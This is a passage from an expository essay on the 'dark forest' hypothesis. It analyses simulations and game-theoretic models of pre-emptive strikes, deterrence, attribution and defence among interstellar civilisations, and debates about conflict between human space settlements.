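Ou also ran two simulations. One models natural selection among a hundred civilisations placed at random on a map whose edges join up. Each inherits two traits: whether it broadcasts, and whether it is hostile, meaning that it strikes everything it finds. Ten per cent are hostile. News and weapons travel at the speed of light, a failed strike brings retaliation, and any strike may reveal the attacker to everyone else. When a civilisation dies, a copy of a survivor replaces it, usually with the same traits, and survivors with more peaceful contacts are more likely to be copied.

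When strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time, the table predicts that peaceful civilisations should strike, but in the simulation the striking trait fell to two per cent or less in all twelve runs. The table assumes that each side has found the other, which was rare in the simulation. A civilisation that struck everything it found mostly killed neighbours that did not know it existed, and the risks of failure and exposure outweighed the few attacks it prevented. Striking lasted only in a much harsher universe, with 30 per cent hostile civilisations, a 95 per cent success rate and strikes that nobody else could see. Even there, it was the majority choice among the non-hostile civilisations in only four of twelve runs.

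In the second simulation, each civilisation watches what happens to others and calculates what to do using Ou's formulas, adjusted for differences in strength and for the chance that a neighbour has not seen it. Civilisations appear at different times, start small and grow, and occasionally become five times more capable in a single jump. An attack is more likely to succeed when the attacker is strong and the target is weak.

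These civilisations struck often, but they chose their targets by size.

| Size of the civilisation found | How often a non-hostile civilisation struck it |
|---|---|
| At least five times smaller | 68% |
| Two to five times smaller | 60% |
| About equal | 1% |
| Larger | Never |

Removing all the hostile civilisations made almost no difference. The typical civilisation struck 37 per cent of those it found, compared with 36 per cent when some were hostile. Only about 13 per cent of newcomers survived their first hundred steps, and most of the rest died before finding anyone.

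The simulations disagree partly because they differ in which civilisations can be targeted. In the selection simulation, all civilisations are equally strong, and one with the striking trait has to strike everything. In the second simulation, a civilisation can target only the neighbours too weak to strike back. When Ou made all capabilities equal and constant, nobody struck first and 87 per cent of newcomers survived.

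The killing also depended on very cheap weapons. Ou set the cost of a strike at 0.05 per cent of the loss from extinction. By the formula for *r*\*, a strike on a weak neighbour that is nearly certain to succeed is then justified once the feared chance of being destroyed reaches about 0.05 per cent. Civilisations initially believed that any civilisation found by another had about a 0.5 per cent chance of being destroyed, which was already above that threshold. When Ou made strikes a hundred times more expensive, the typical civilisation struck only one per cent of those it found.

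Ou calls the simulations illustrations rather than evidence about the universe, and their sensitivity to cost shows why. They still help show where the danger lies. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, a much weaker side faces little risk of a pre-emptive strike, because its stronger opponent has no need to fear it. In Ou's second universe, a newcomer is still in danger, because a strong neighbour can destroy it at almost no cost or risk.

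### Civilisations that would rather not attack

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, studied the same danger in a model where civilisations have moral preferences. Each of the two civilisations has technology that grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. More technology lets a civilisation see and attack farther. At each step, one of them, chosen at random, can attack, conceal some of its technology or do nothing. An attack on a weaker civilisation within range always succeeds and returns it to the start of its technological growth. Each side knows where the other is but has only a rough idea of its technology.

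Kuusela and Roy scored being destroyed as −1 and varied the score for attacking from −0.2 to 0.1. A civilisation that scores 0 for attacking is "selfish", meaning it does not care what happens to its neighbour. One that scores −0.1 is "weakly universalist" and considers attacking its neighbour a tenth as bad as being destroyed itself.

When attacking brought a positive reward, about half of all actions were attacks. When it brought a loss, attacks almost disappeared. When the reward was exactly zero, about a quarter of actions were attacks, and Kuusela and Roy conclude that selfish civilisations always create a warlike universe. Much of that violence seems to come from indifference. The weaker side was usually too weak for the stronger one to foresee any danger from it. Attacking and doing nothing were therefore worth the same, and the stronger side attacked about half the time, as if at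 random. Even a slight dislike of killing, or a small price for the weapon, might have stopped most of these attacks.

Kuusela and Roy then looked at a strong civilisation whose weaker neighbour might overtake it. An attack in this situation is preventive, because the neighbour cannot yet strike, though they call it pre-emptive. They also compared a shallow reasoner, which assumes that its neighbour acts at random, with a deeper reasoner, which assumes that its neighbour is a shallow reasoner with aims of its own.

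| The strong civilisation | What it believes about its neighbour | How often it attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, shallow or deeper reasoner | It may overtake | Always |
| Weakly universalist, shallow reasoner | It acts at random | More often the surer it was of being overtaken |
| Weakly universalist, deeper reasoner | It is certainly weakly universalist too | Never |
| Weakly universalist, deeper reasoner | It is equally likely to be selfish or weakly universalist | Up to about 23% of runs |

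A mildly benevolent civilisation that knew its neighbour's type was less dangerous when it reasoned more deeply. At shallow depths it feared that a stronger neighbour might attack at random, but with further reasoning it realised that the neighbour, once ahead, would be safe and have no reason to attack. In Liu's chain of suspicion, by contrast, thinking further about the other side only increases the fear.

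When the strong civilisation could not tell whether its neighbour was selfish and was most confident of being overtaken, it attacked between 14 and 23 per cent of the time, depending on what it thought the neighbour expected. The error margins were just under 25 percentage points, so no single figure is reliable. But the rate was above zero in all four of these settings, and zero in all sixteen where the neighbour's type was known. Uncertainty about type therefore probably causes some attacks in this model, though the runs do not show how many.

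Several of the model's rules make attacking easier than it would be between stars. Weapons and observations arrive instantly, and a stronger attacker never fails. Kuusela and Roy note Korhonen's argument that a target might become stronger than its attacker before the attack arrived. They also assume that each side knows where the other is, which they call "clearly not a valid assumption" for the real universe. They allow that civilisations might be able to send a simple message such as "I am not a threat", although a civilisation that was a threat could send the same message.

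### Many hunters and one planet

Navarro and Pereau model several situations from Liu's trilogy, including one that does not depend on fear between two particular neighbours. As Dam describes it, many civilisations have discovered the same planet, and any of them can destroy it anonymously. All would benefit from its destruction, but each would prefer that another spent the resources to attack it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma.

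Suppose each hunter gains *v* if the planet is destroyed and loses *c* by launching. A hunter has no preference between launching and holding back only if its expected benefit from launching, *v* times the chance that nobody else launches, equals *c*. The chance that nobody else launches must therefore be *c*/*v*. If *c* is a tenth of *v*, that chance is ten per cent. With a hundred hunters, each then launches with a probability of about 2.3 per cent, and there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one does. Adding more hunters makes each one less likely to attack but barely lowers the chance that the planet is attacked.

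This is a stronger prediction of attack than any two-player model gives, but it assumes that every hunter expects to gain more from the planet's destruction than it would lose by launching. If *v* is less than *c*, nobody launches. According to Dam, the payoffs in two of Navarro and Pereau's other games already include the destruction of a civilisation that reveals itself. Those games can't show whether exposure would be fatal, only what a civilisation should do if it is.

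Kwan Hong Tan's two preprints of September 2026 are closer to Ou's conclusions. In *Reconstructing the Dark Forest as a Bayesian Game*, a civilisation that receives a signal attacks once its suspicion reaches a threshold that depends on the two civilisations' circumstances. Dam quotes Tan's view that an effective first strike is "a necessary strategic component" of a dark forest. *When Does a Dark Forest Emerge?* simulates a galaxy that civilisations enter and leave, and in which those near an attack become more hostile. Tan concludes that a dark forest appears only under some conditions. Ou and Tan agree that the outcome depends on how effective a first strike is. In space, a first strike might fail to protect the attacker even if it destroyed the target.

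### Strikes that cross in flight

The essay *Colder Wars* argues that pre-emptive strikes in space are "nigh-guaranteed". A pre-emptive strike is worthwhile only if it stops the feared attack. In the table of risks for *q* = 0.7, A's risk from striking is 21 per cent in every row, even when B is certain to strike too. That is correct only if A's strike arrives before B has fired, because destroying B does not stop a weapon that is already on its way.

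If the two strikes always cross, B's strike can destroy A whether or not A's own succeeds. A's risk from striking becomes *rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*q*. The first term is the whole risk from waiting, so striking never makes A safer, and fear of an attack, however strong, gives A no reason to strike. In the table, the risk from striking rises to 26, 48 and 70 per cent, compared with 7, 38.5 and 70 per cent from waiting.

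Kuusela and Roy's model rules out crossing strikes, because civilisations take turns and their weapons arrive instantly. Dam's model allows them, since an agent destroyed in one step still acts in that step. A strike can still be useful in Dam's model because it may prevent attacks in later steps. Similarly, if B intended to keep firing in space, a strike too late to stop its first salvo might stop the second.

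Strikes cross when the second side launches before the first side's strike arrives. An American missile that took thirty minutes to arrive could destroy a Soviet missile that took hours to fuel. If A and B are 50 light years apart, A's view of B is already 50 years old when A fires, and a projectile at 99 per cent of light speed takes another 50.5 years to get there. B therefore has about a century from the moment A observed to launch before A's strike arrives.

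Let *f* be the chance that A's strike reaches a B that means to attack before B has launched. Ignoring the cost of striking, the fear needed to justify a strike rises from 1 − *q* to

(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*(1 − *f*)).

In the next table, *q* is 0.7 and a B that intends to attack has a one per cent chance of launching each year. Both numbers are invented.

| Distance in light years | Years in which B could launch | Chance that A's strike arrives first | Chance of attack needed to justify striking |
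|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 82% | 34% |
| 50 | 101 | 36% | 54% |
| 100 | 201 | 13% | 76% |
| 200 | 402 | 2% | 96% |

If ten per cent of civilisations are hostile and the rest are equally likely to strike or refrain, the chance of attack is 55 per cent. Striking is therefore risk-dominant only at distances up to a little over 50 light years. If B would launch as soon as it found A, the limit would be much shorter. Distance makes it harder for two sides to trust each other, but it also makes a pre-emptive strike less likely to save anyone.

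Preventive attacks are different because their targets may not be able to fire for centuries. If B needs 500 years to build an interstellar weapon, a strike from 50 light years away will arrive in time. But Liu justifies prevention on the grounds that B may advance suddenly. If B could go from radio to interstellar weapons in 50 years, A could not count on its strike arriving before B was armed, or while B was still weak enough to destroy. The possibility of faster advances therefore strengthens the motive for a preventive attack but makes the attack less likely to work.

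80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, compares beams with fast projectiles in its discussion of war in space. Projectiles can correct their course in flight, but they travel slower than light, so the defender may see them coming. A projectile fired at 90 per cent of light speed would give up to 250,000 years of warning from 2.5 million light years away, and about five and a half years from 50 light years away. A civilisation that had never intended to attack could use that time to fire back. A beam gives no warning, but its operators must aim it using old information and cannot correct its course. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a weapon that is likely to hit and one that gives the victim no chance to reply. Ou's formula assumes a success rate without specifying which weapon achieves it.

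### What else would have to be true?

A success rate of 0.7 may be too high. Korhonen argues that building a completely effective first-strike force, and gathering timely intelligence for it, will always be far more complicated than building an effective deterrent. Suppose a weapon has a 95 per cent chance of destroying any one settlement, and the outcomes are independent. Then *q* is 0.95 against a civilisation with one planet, but for one with sixteen settlements, the chance of destroying them all is 0.95 to the power of sixteen, or 0.44. That is just below 0.45, the threshold at which striking stops being risk-dominant in Ou's example, even if strikes never cross and the attacker knows where every settlement is.

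A young civilisation on one planet would not have this protection, and the strong civilisations in Ou's second simulation usually struck this kind of target. Much of its safety would depend on whether its neighbours object to killing.

In Ou's model, the cost of striking, *K*, can include the attacker's moral objections as well as the price of the weapon. With ten per cent hostile civilisations and *q* at 0.7, striking is no longer risk-dominant once *K* is more than 17.5 per cent of *M*. A civilisation that thought its neighbour equally likely to strike or wait would therefore wait if it considered destroying that neighbour a fifth as bad as its own extinction, but would strike if it considered it a tenth as bad, like Kuusela and Roy's weak universalists. If a strike were almost certain to succeed, even the civilisation with the stronger moral objection would strike, because a chance of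 only about 20 per cent that its neighbour would strike would be enough.

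## Would the threat of retaliation work across light years?

In several of these models, civilisations held back because a target that survived a strike could strike back, as the superpowers could. Korhonen argues that this threat would restrain civilisations in space even if they could never talk, since no attacker could be sure of escaping revenge. Critics answer that a victim might die before it could retaliate, or might never learn who had attacked it.

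### The case for deterrence

Any ship fast enough to reach another star in a reasonable time has enough kinetic energy to be used as a bomb. This table gives Korhonen's figures for the kinetic energy of one tonne at various speeds and compares them with the combined yield of the world's nuclear weapons, which he puts at 6.5 gigatons.

| Share of light speed | Energy of one tonne (gigatons of TNT) | Compared with all nuclear weapons |
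|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.107 | A sixtieth |
| 25% | 0.709 | A ninth |
| 50% | 3.33 | Half |
| 75% | 11 | 1.7 times |
| 99% | 130.8 | 20 times |

A real probe would be much heavier. Korhonen estimates that one like Daedalus, a starship British engineers designed in the 1970s, would hit with about 145 gigatons at 12 per cent of light speed. A telescope as sensitive as Hubble might spot it half a day to a day before impact. A victim could therefore retaliate without matching its attacker's technology, because one crude probe could devastate the attacker's home planet. To prevent this, the attacker would have to find and destroy everything that could ever launch one.

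Finding everything is hard because the attacker's information is old. Korhonen treats the galaxy as a disc 100,000 light years across and 1,000 thick. If it held a million evenly spaced civilisations, the average volume per civilisation would be about 7.9 million cubic light years, and neighbours would be roughly 200 light years apart. A weapon aimed using light from that distance would arrive at least 400 years after the light left the target. With 100,000 civilisations, the distance would be 430 light years and the delay at least 860 years.

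Up-to-date information could also mislead. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century raider who sees pleasure boats off a modern beach resort and concludes from their sails that his galleon is safe.

Some of the victims might survive the first attack in small habitats in the outer reaches of their planetary system, or on ships that had already left for other stars. Korhonen writes that 5,000 survivors growing by one per cent a year could become seven billion in little more than 700 years. That would take growth of two per cent; at one per cent it would take about 1,400 years. The correction does little harm to his argument, because an attacker 200 light years away would wait 200 years for the light that showed who was left, and a second salvo would take at least another 200 to arrive. In that time, if the survivors still had somewhere to live, 5,000 people could become about 270,000 at one per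 cent or nearly 14 million at two.

Survivors could take their time to retaliate. Cold War governments kept missiles ready to launch on warning because they had only minutes to act. If a counterattack takes two centuries to arrive, launching it ten years late makes little difference, so nobody needs forces on alert, and a false alarm is less likely to start a war. Survivors would also have fewer reasons for restraint than a government on Earth, since no fallout would drift back to them.

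Korhonen adds an argument meant to cover much stronger attackers. Such a civilisation would gain no safety by destroying a neighbour that could never hurt it, and would have to fear retaliation from one that could. The argument leaves out a neighbour that is harmless now but could become dangerous later. Korhonen accepts that a hostile civilisation listening to Earth today would face such a neighbour, as the United States did before the first Soviet bomb. He relies on the delay imposed by distance to protect the weaker side. By his estimate, anyone who noticed Earth's radio leakage would have to attack this century, with forces already within about 100 light years, or face a civilisation with a sizable presence in space. That estimate assumes humans will settle space fairly soon.

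### What does an 18.5 per cent risk mean?

Korhonen puts these difficulties into one formula. An attacker goes unpunished only if it identifies the right targets, hits them hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and has no third civilisation able and willing to attack it in turn. If the chances of these are *p*₁ to *p*₄, the chance of punishment is

1 − *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄.

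An attacker that is 95 per cent certain of each of the four conditions still has about an 18.5 per cent chance of being punished (1 − 0.95⁴). At 90 per cent certainty, the chance is about 34 per cent. To reduce it to one per cent, the attacker would have to be about 99.75 per cent certain of each condition.

Multiplying the chances is correct only if they are independent, and they probably are not. An attacker with a poor map is likely both to miss targets and to leave survivors. With 95 per cent certainty on each, the risk could range from 5 per cent, if the four failures always happened together, to 20 per cent, if no two ever did. Korhonen's figure is near the top of that range.

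A bigger weakness is that the formula assumes every failed strike is punished. Survivors would also have to work out who attacked them, decide to reply, build a weapon and hit something important. If only one failed strike in four led to a damaging reply, the risk would drop from 18.5 per cent to less than 5.

Even a small risk of retaliation might be enough to deter an attack. Korhonen starts from the threat to destroy ten cities, which was considered an adequate deterrent between the United States and Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8 per cent of the country's people, and some analysts think a smaller threat would be enough. He concludes that an expected loss of between 1 and 10 per cent of everything the attacker has should be a credible deterrent. An 18.5 per cent chance of losing a home planet, where nearly everyone lives, is well above that range. If the attacker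 had sixteen equal settlements and retaliation would destroy only one, the same chance would mean an expected loss of about 1.2 per cent, barely within the range. The threat is therefore strongest against civilisations that live in one place. Korhonen thinks these are also the most likely to attack out of fear, because they are so vulnerable.

The formula also leaves out the risk of doing nothing. Suppose that a reply would be as deadly as an attack by the neighbour, and that a successful strike would remove the danger for good. A civilisation that cared only about its own survival would then strike if it put its chance of being destroyed by that neighbour above 18.5 per cent, even if it did not expect an attack soon. A risk of one in 2,000 a year adds up to 18 per cent over 400 years. The 1950s case for preventive war rests on the same arithmetic, and both arguments fail if the yearly risk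 falls fast enough.

A frightened civilisation could also spread out instead of attacking. If it can send a weapon to another star, it can probably build habitats that its neighbour cannot find. These would protect it from a first strike, so it would have less reason to attack. But they would protect it equally well from retaliation, so the threat of retaliation would be less likely to deter it.

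### An attack without a return address

Deterrence on Earth depends on knowing whom to punish. Satellites can trace a missile to the country that launched it. *Colder Wars* points out that even a smuggled nuclear bomb would leave evidence, because the mix of isotopes in its fallout varies with where its uranium or plutonium was made.

An attacker could hide its identity by using objects from the victim's own planetary system as weapons. *Colder Wars* describes ships secretly entering the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, and sending some of those bodies towards the inner planets. The belt may hold 70,000 bodies more than 100 kilometres across, though much smaller ones would be enough. An object with the mass of Halley's Comet, about 200 billion tonnes, would release more than 21,000 gigatons if it hit Earth at 30 kilometres a second. Survivors who analysed the debris would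 learn only that it came from their own system, and they might not even realise they had been attacked. An attacker could also take an object from one neighbour's system and throw it at another neighbour, so that the victim would retaliate against the wrong civilisation.

This kind of secrecy would risk early detection. The ships would have to slow down on arrival, probably by firing their engines towards their targets, who might see the exhaust. An object falling unpowered from 40 times Earth's distance from the Sun would take about 46 years to reach Earth's orbit, giving astronomers decades to notice it. A fast projectile launched directly from the attacker's home would arrive sooner, but its path would hint at its origin. If distant sensors could trace that path back to within a cone one degree wide, only two or three stars within 200 light years would fall inside the cone. An attacker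 could mislead the victim by launching from elsewhere, but would first have to send the launcher there.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled deterrence with cyberattacks in mind. Several potential attackers face one defender, who has only imperfect evidence of who attacked. The defender may see an attack when there was none, miss a real one, or blame the wrong party. It gains by punishing the guilty and loses by punishing the innocent, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough of who attacked.

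All three mistakes have happened on Earth:

- In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. Hackers working for the party's Michigan branch had staged it as a test.
- Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts and incompetence for more than a year while the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked their centrifuges.
- In 1998 the United States at first blamed Iraq for break-ins at military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

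The model shows why a defender cannot deter its neighbours one at a time. Suppose C retaliates against any neighbour it thinks at least 40 per cent likely to be guilty, and the evidence after an attack fits A and B equally well. If A and B are equally aggressive, C thinks each is 50 per cent likely to be guilty and punishes both, so both have reason to hold back. If A becomes twice as aggressive as B, C's suspicion of A rises to 67 per cent and its suspicion of B falls to 33 per cent, so B can attack without being punished. Baliga and colleagues describe such attackers as hiding behind a more aggressive one. According to American officials, Russian military hackers did this when they used North Korean internet addresses to disrupt the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

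C cannot solve the problem by striking everyone it suspects, because only the added risk of punishment from attacking deters B. If B would suffer retaliation 60 per cent of the time after attacking and 50 per cent of the time when nobody had attacked, an attack would add only ten percentage points to its risk.

Better sensors can weaken deterrence. Suppose a certain kind of debris has always meant an attack by A, because C never detected B's attacks. A new telescope detects B's attacks too but cannot distinguish them from A's. The debris is now weaker evidence against A, and C may stop retaliating against either. Baliga and colleagues find that C would do best to commit in advance to a policy of retaliation, but that it should sometimes retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous.

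*Colder Wars* suggests a fleet that waits in deep space, listening for regular broadcasts from home, and sets off to retaliate if they stop. The fleet would survive a first strike, but its crew would not know from the silence whom to attack. If they had orders to destroy a particular neighbour, the fleet would deter only that neighbour, and a broken transmitter could start a war.

The defender in the model has a list of suspects. Two civilisations that have found each other are in a similar position, since each would be the other's obvious suspect. But if a civilisation strikes a neighbour that has never detected it, the survivors have nobody to suspect, and retaliation is a threat only if they can trace the weapon. Korhonen's formula does not account for this kind of attack, although Liu's hunters contemplate many of them.

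A hidden habitat, like the secret Soviet Perimeter system, can deter only attackers who suspect it exists. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, found that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by advertising its power to retaliate, even if the attacker cannot check the claim. Civilisations that cannot communicate cannot advertise this power, so Korhonen's argument has to rest on the attacker's own doubt that it has seen everything.

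### Does attack or defence have the advantage in space?

Planets are easy to hit because astronomers can predict their positions centuries ahead. Anything that can steer is much harder to hit from far away. The table shows how far a free-floating habitat would be from its expected position if it changed its speed by one metre a second, a slow walking pace, just after the attacker last saw it.

| Distance to the attacker | Age of the information when a beam arrives | Distance from the expected position |
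|---|---|---|
| 1 light hour | 2 hours | 7 km |
| 10 light years | 20 years | 630,000 km |
| 200 light years | 400 years | 13 million km |
| 2.5 million light years (the Andromeda galaxy) | 5 million years | 160 billion km |

At 200 light years, the attacker would have to search a circle about 25 million kilometres across. A beam 1,000 kilometres wide would cover one part in 600 million of it. 80,000 Hours concludes that a war between two well-prepared galaxies would strongly favour the defender. Within a single planetary system, a habitat could hardly dodge.

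Dodging works less well against projectiles, because they can steer, but the defender only has to push them off course. A projectile heading for the centre of Earth would miss if it were given a sideways speed of one metre a second 74 days before impact. With the twelve hours' warning that Korhonen estimates for a Daedalus-type probe, the sideways speed would have to be about 150 metres a second. *Colder Wars* gives reasons to doubt that defenders could manage this against a guided asteroid. Breaking it up would leave the same mass heading towards them, and an asteroid armed with its own lasers could destroy whatever they sent to deflect it. The essay leaves open which side would win.

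The best defence against projectiles may be a set of very large lasers, which would also be a formidable weapon. A civilisation might need the same lasers to send power to its ships, so a distant observer could not tell what they were for. In Jervis's terms, defence would look the same as attack but would have the advantage, which makes the security dilemma milder. A neighbour could protect itself by scattering its habitats instead of destroying the lasers.

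The dangerous period comes earlier, while one side still lives on a planet. An attacker would have to destroy that side before it scattered, much as American advocates of preventive war wanted to act before the Soviet Union had a large arsenal. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker could also scatter during those years. If defence becomes easy for both sides, the attacker can no longer win, but it has little reason to be afraid.

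Travelling close to the speed of light can make a civilisation more vulnerable. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, consider a civilisation whose ships travel so fast that one year on board lasts 10,000 years outside. Its people could cross the galaxy within a lifetime, but a 100-kilogram object in their path would hit with about as much energy as the impact associated with the dinosaurs' extinction. The ships could barely swerve, moving less than 50,000 kilometres sideways in a year of outside time if the people on board can stand only about Earth's gravity. Rivals could also develop quickly by the ship's clock. On a ship heading for Earth, human history from hunter-gatherers to the Voyager probes would take about a year. Reiss and Feng think these risks give such a civilisation a strong motive to hide or to destroy possible rivals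 early. An ambusher would have to predict the ship's path, however, because light from a ship one light year away would arrive only 0.15 seconds before the ship itself.

### Fear between human settlements

Humans may face some of these problems without meeting any aliens. In Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), the philosopher Phil Torres argued that settling space could make human extinction more likely. Torres also made the case in an academic article, which the philosopher John Danaher explains step by step in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a common ruler fight over resources, out of fear and for reputation, and that only a powerful state, which he called Leviathan, could stop them.

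Torres thinks nobody could build a Leviathan for settlements around different stars. Distance would prevent them from sharing institutions. Settlers would evolve, or redesign themselves, into species with different emotions and ways of thinking. Their weapons might be powerful enough to make deterrence unreliable. Torres also imagines settlers who come to believe that preventing suffering matters above all else and set out to kill every creature that can suffer. A threat of retaliation might not deter them, because they would not mind dying.

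Danaher argues, by contrast, that distant settlements have little to fight about because they do not share resources and seldom communicate. He asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. This is a good argument against expecting a war over resources. It is less convincing about wars started out of fear, since settlers who knew how much damage a one-tonne probe could do might care a great deal.

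In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney considers dangers nearer Earth, describing six threats from expansion into space. The main one, according to Futurism's *Phantom Menace*, is the military use of equipment that settlers would need. For example, a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Deudney would postpone settling space until there is peace on Earth. He does not expect strong government to make expansion safe. In a passage that appears in *Is space colonization desirable?*, he argues that expansion is more likely to lead to "the perfection of despotism" than to protect freedom. A critical review, Centauri Dreams' *Dark Skies* (2020), objects that staying on Earth would not stop people from developing other technologies he fears, such as nanotechnology.

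Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* reports a more hopeful view from the astrobiologist Charles Cockell. He thinks mutually assured destruction might keep the peace within the Solar System, because a hole in a settlement's dome could kill thousands. Earth is vulnerable too, since its gravity speeds up anything that falls on it. But by Wohlstetter's test, a settlement that one missile could destroy would invite a first strike. Settlements in the Solar System could at least talk. A message between Earth and Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes, and inspectors could make the trip in months.

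Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replied to Torres. He argues that aggression is a product of natural selection, so beings that had left biological evolution behind would probably be more peaceful. He also thinks that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in intelligence, supplies and the ability to concentrate their forces, and that raiders would have no reason to fight for resources while billions of stars were undefended. On weapons that could destroy whole galaxies, he calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would require converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy.

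This argument is persuasive about conquest, which requires an army to slow down, arrive and hold territory. An attacker that only wants to destroy a planet needs neither supplies nor a landing force, and Torres's argument would still work if the largest weapons could destroy only planets. Ćirković's claim about aggression is also less persuasive when the motive is fear, because a being with no instinct for violence could still calculate that striking was safer than waiting.

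His best point may be that staying at home does not avoid the danger. If powerful weapons and hostile strangers are common in space, a humanity confined to Earth would be an easy target. *Space settlement and the time of perils* makes a similar case for spreading out. It accepts that many settlements, perhaps most, would be vulnerable, but doubts that all of them would be. This argument answers the fear of extinction better than the fear of war, because a war that destroyed nine settlements out of ten would be the worst catastrophe in history even though humanity survived.

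### Would long-lived civilisations be cautious?

Korhonen suggests that aggressive civilisations may tend to fare worse in the long run. He cites psychologist Albert Harrison's 2000 paper on the stability of belligerent and peaceful societies, and a 1994 simulation of international politics by Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll. He takes the simulation to suggest that aggressors do worse over time than peaceful groups that stay vigilant and work together, even if retaliation is slow.

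His own figures show how this might work in space. If each attack carries an 18.5 per cent risk of fatal retaliation, only about 13 per cent of aggressors would survive ten attacks, so most very old civilisations would be ones that seldom attacked. But if attackers chose weak targets and the risk was half a per cent, 95 per cent would survive ten attacks, and selection would have little effect. Ou's two simulations disagreed partly because civilisations could single out weak targets only in the second.

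Selection also needs many encounters. If civilisations are so rare that most never meet another, neither aggression nor restraint makes much difference to which of them survive. Korhonen argues from the same rarity that few civilisations would have fought aliens often, which is the only way an attacker can learn how well its methods work against them. To be 95 per cent confident, from experience alone, that its attacks succeed at least 95 per cent of the time, an attacker would need 59 successes in a row. At a distance of 200 light years, it would wait at least 400 years to see the result of each one. Tests on empty planets could show whether a weapon hits hard enough, but not whether the attacker has overlooked a hidden habitat.

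Experience of this kind would teach a civilisation to avoid unnecessary risks, but not necessarily to be peaceful. A cautious civilisation might leave alone a neighbour spread across many habitats, because it could never be sure of destroying them all. It might still attack a young civilisation on a single planet if it thought waiting was the bigger risk.

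## What changes if unseen civilisations may be watching?

Washington and Moscow knew which other states could interfere in their quarrel and where those states were. A civilisation considering an attack on its neighbour would not know who else might interfere, or from where. A third civilisation might see the strike and punish it, might already be protecting the neighbour, or might be planning to attack both.

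### Why the list of neighbours is never complete

Dam starts from the physical fact that anything that stores knowledge or builds weapons takes up space and gives off some heat. A good enough telescope could therefore detect it, though it may not have been detected yet. A colony also can't be seen if it was founded too recently for its light to have arrived.

Suppose a region contains twenty civilisations on average, scattered at random, and a survey has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. The survey will miss one on average, and has a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one. To reduce that chance to one per cent, the survey would need a 99.95 per cent chance of finding each civilisation.

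### Who might see the strike?

Korhonen argues that an attacker could kill every member of the victim civilisation and still be in danger from witnesses. Civilisations that saw the unprovoked attack would have reason to think they might be next, and might strike the attacker first. The attacker would probably know less about these witnesses than about its victim.

If civilisations are far apart, the victim has centuries to spread out before an attacker's weapon arrives. The weapon arrives sooner when they are close together, but more of them can watch. In Korhonen's model of the galaxy, about 67 civilisations would be within 500 light years of the victim if there were a million in total, and about seven if there were 100,000.

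Korhonen thinks the most likely witnesses to an attack belong to the same species as the victim or the attacker, because where intelligent life is rare, most inhabited systems near a civilisation may be its own species' colonies. The victim's colonies could warn each other and take revenge. The attacker's colonies might also turn on it, because they compete with it for the same kinds of habitat and an avenger might not tell them apart from the attacker.

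Chao Yu made a similar argument in *The Dark Forest Rule* (2015), which Dam quotes. Liu's hunter shoots whatever he finds, but Yu argues that "a hunter shooting the child may involve a more dangerous risk", because stronger hunters may come looking for whoever fired. Yu concludes that a civilisation that discovers another should reduce its outside contact instead of attacking.

A distant civilisation might not notice an attack. The impact of Korhonen's Daedalus-type probe would release about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two millionths of a second. An observer hundreds of light years away would almost certainly miss the flash, though it might notice that the victim's radio signals had stopped. A witness would be much more dangerous to the attacker if it already had instruments in the victim's planetary system.

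Korhonen suggests that such instruments might be there because an advanced civilisation wants to draw out aggressors and destroy them. It might secretly follow younger civilisations, or build decoys that imitate them. Even a few decoys could deter strikes. If one weak-looking neighbour in twenty were a trap that destroyed its attacker, the traps alone would raise the expected loss from a strike to about 5 per cent of the loss from extinction, the level at which strikes almost stopped in Ou's second simulation.

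A witness that punished an attacker could itself be seen by someone stronger, so if fear of witnesses can prevent an attack, it might also prevent the punishment. Korhonen answers that the decisions differ because an attacker has shown its weapons and its willingness to use them, while a stranger who has done nothing may be harmless. This makes punishment more likely than an unprovoked attack, but a frightened witness might still prefer to stay hidden.

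### Does one neighbour imply many?

In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) use unseen civilisations to argue against the Hobbesian trap that Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis had described with two players. If astronomers found a civilisation near Earth, there would probably be many more, because finding one so close would be a strange coincidence if civilisations were rare. None has attacked Earth, so something may be keeping civilisations from attacking, and it may restrain the neighbour too. If both sides assume this, neither has to attack out of fear. The argument is meant to work "regardless of what makes ETIs [extraterrestrial intelligences] not attack each other" (quoted in Dam).

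Finding one civilisation near Earth would be strong evidence that the galaxy contains many. Suppose it contains either a million civilisations or only a thousand, scattered at random. The chance that at least one is within 50 light years of Earth is about 6 per cent if there are a million and 0.007 per cent if there are a thousand. Someone who was 99 per cent sure that there were only a thousand, and then found a neighbour within that distance, should become 91 per cent sure that there were a million. The inference would fail if the two civilisations were close together for some special reason, such as a common origin.

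It is harder to infer from the absence of attacks that some mechanism prevents them, because the other civilisations may be too far away. Earth has sent out strong radio signals for about a century, so nobody more than about 50 light years away could have heard them and hit Earth by now. Even in the crowded galaxy, probably nobody is that close.

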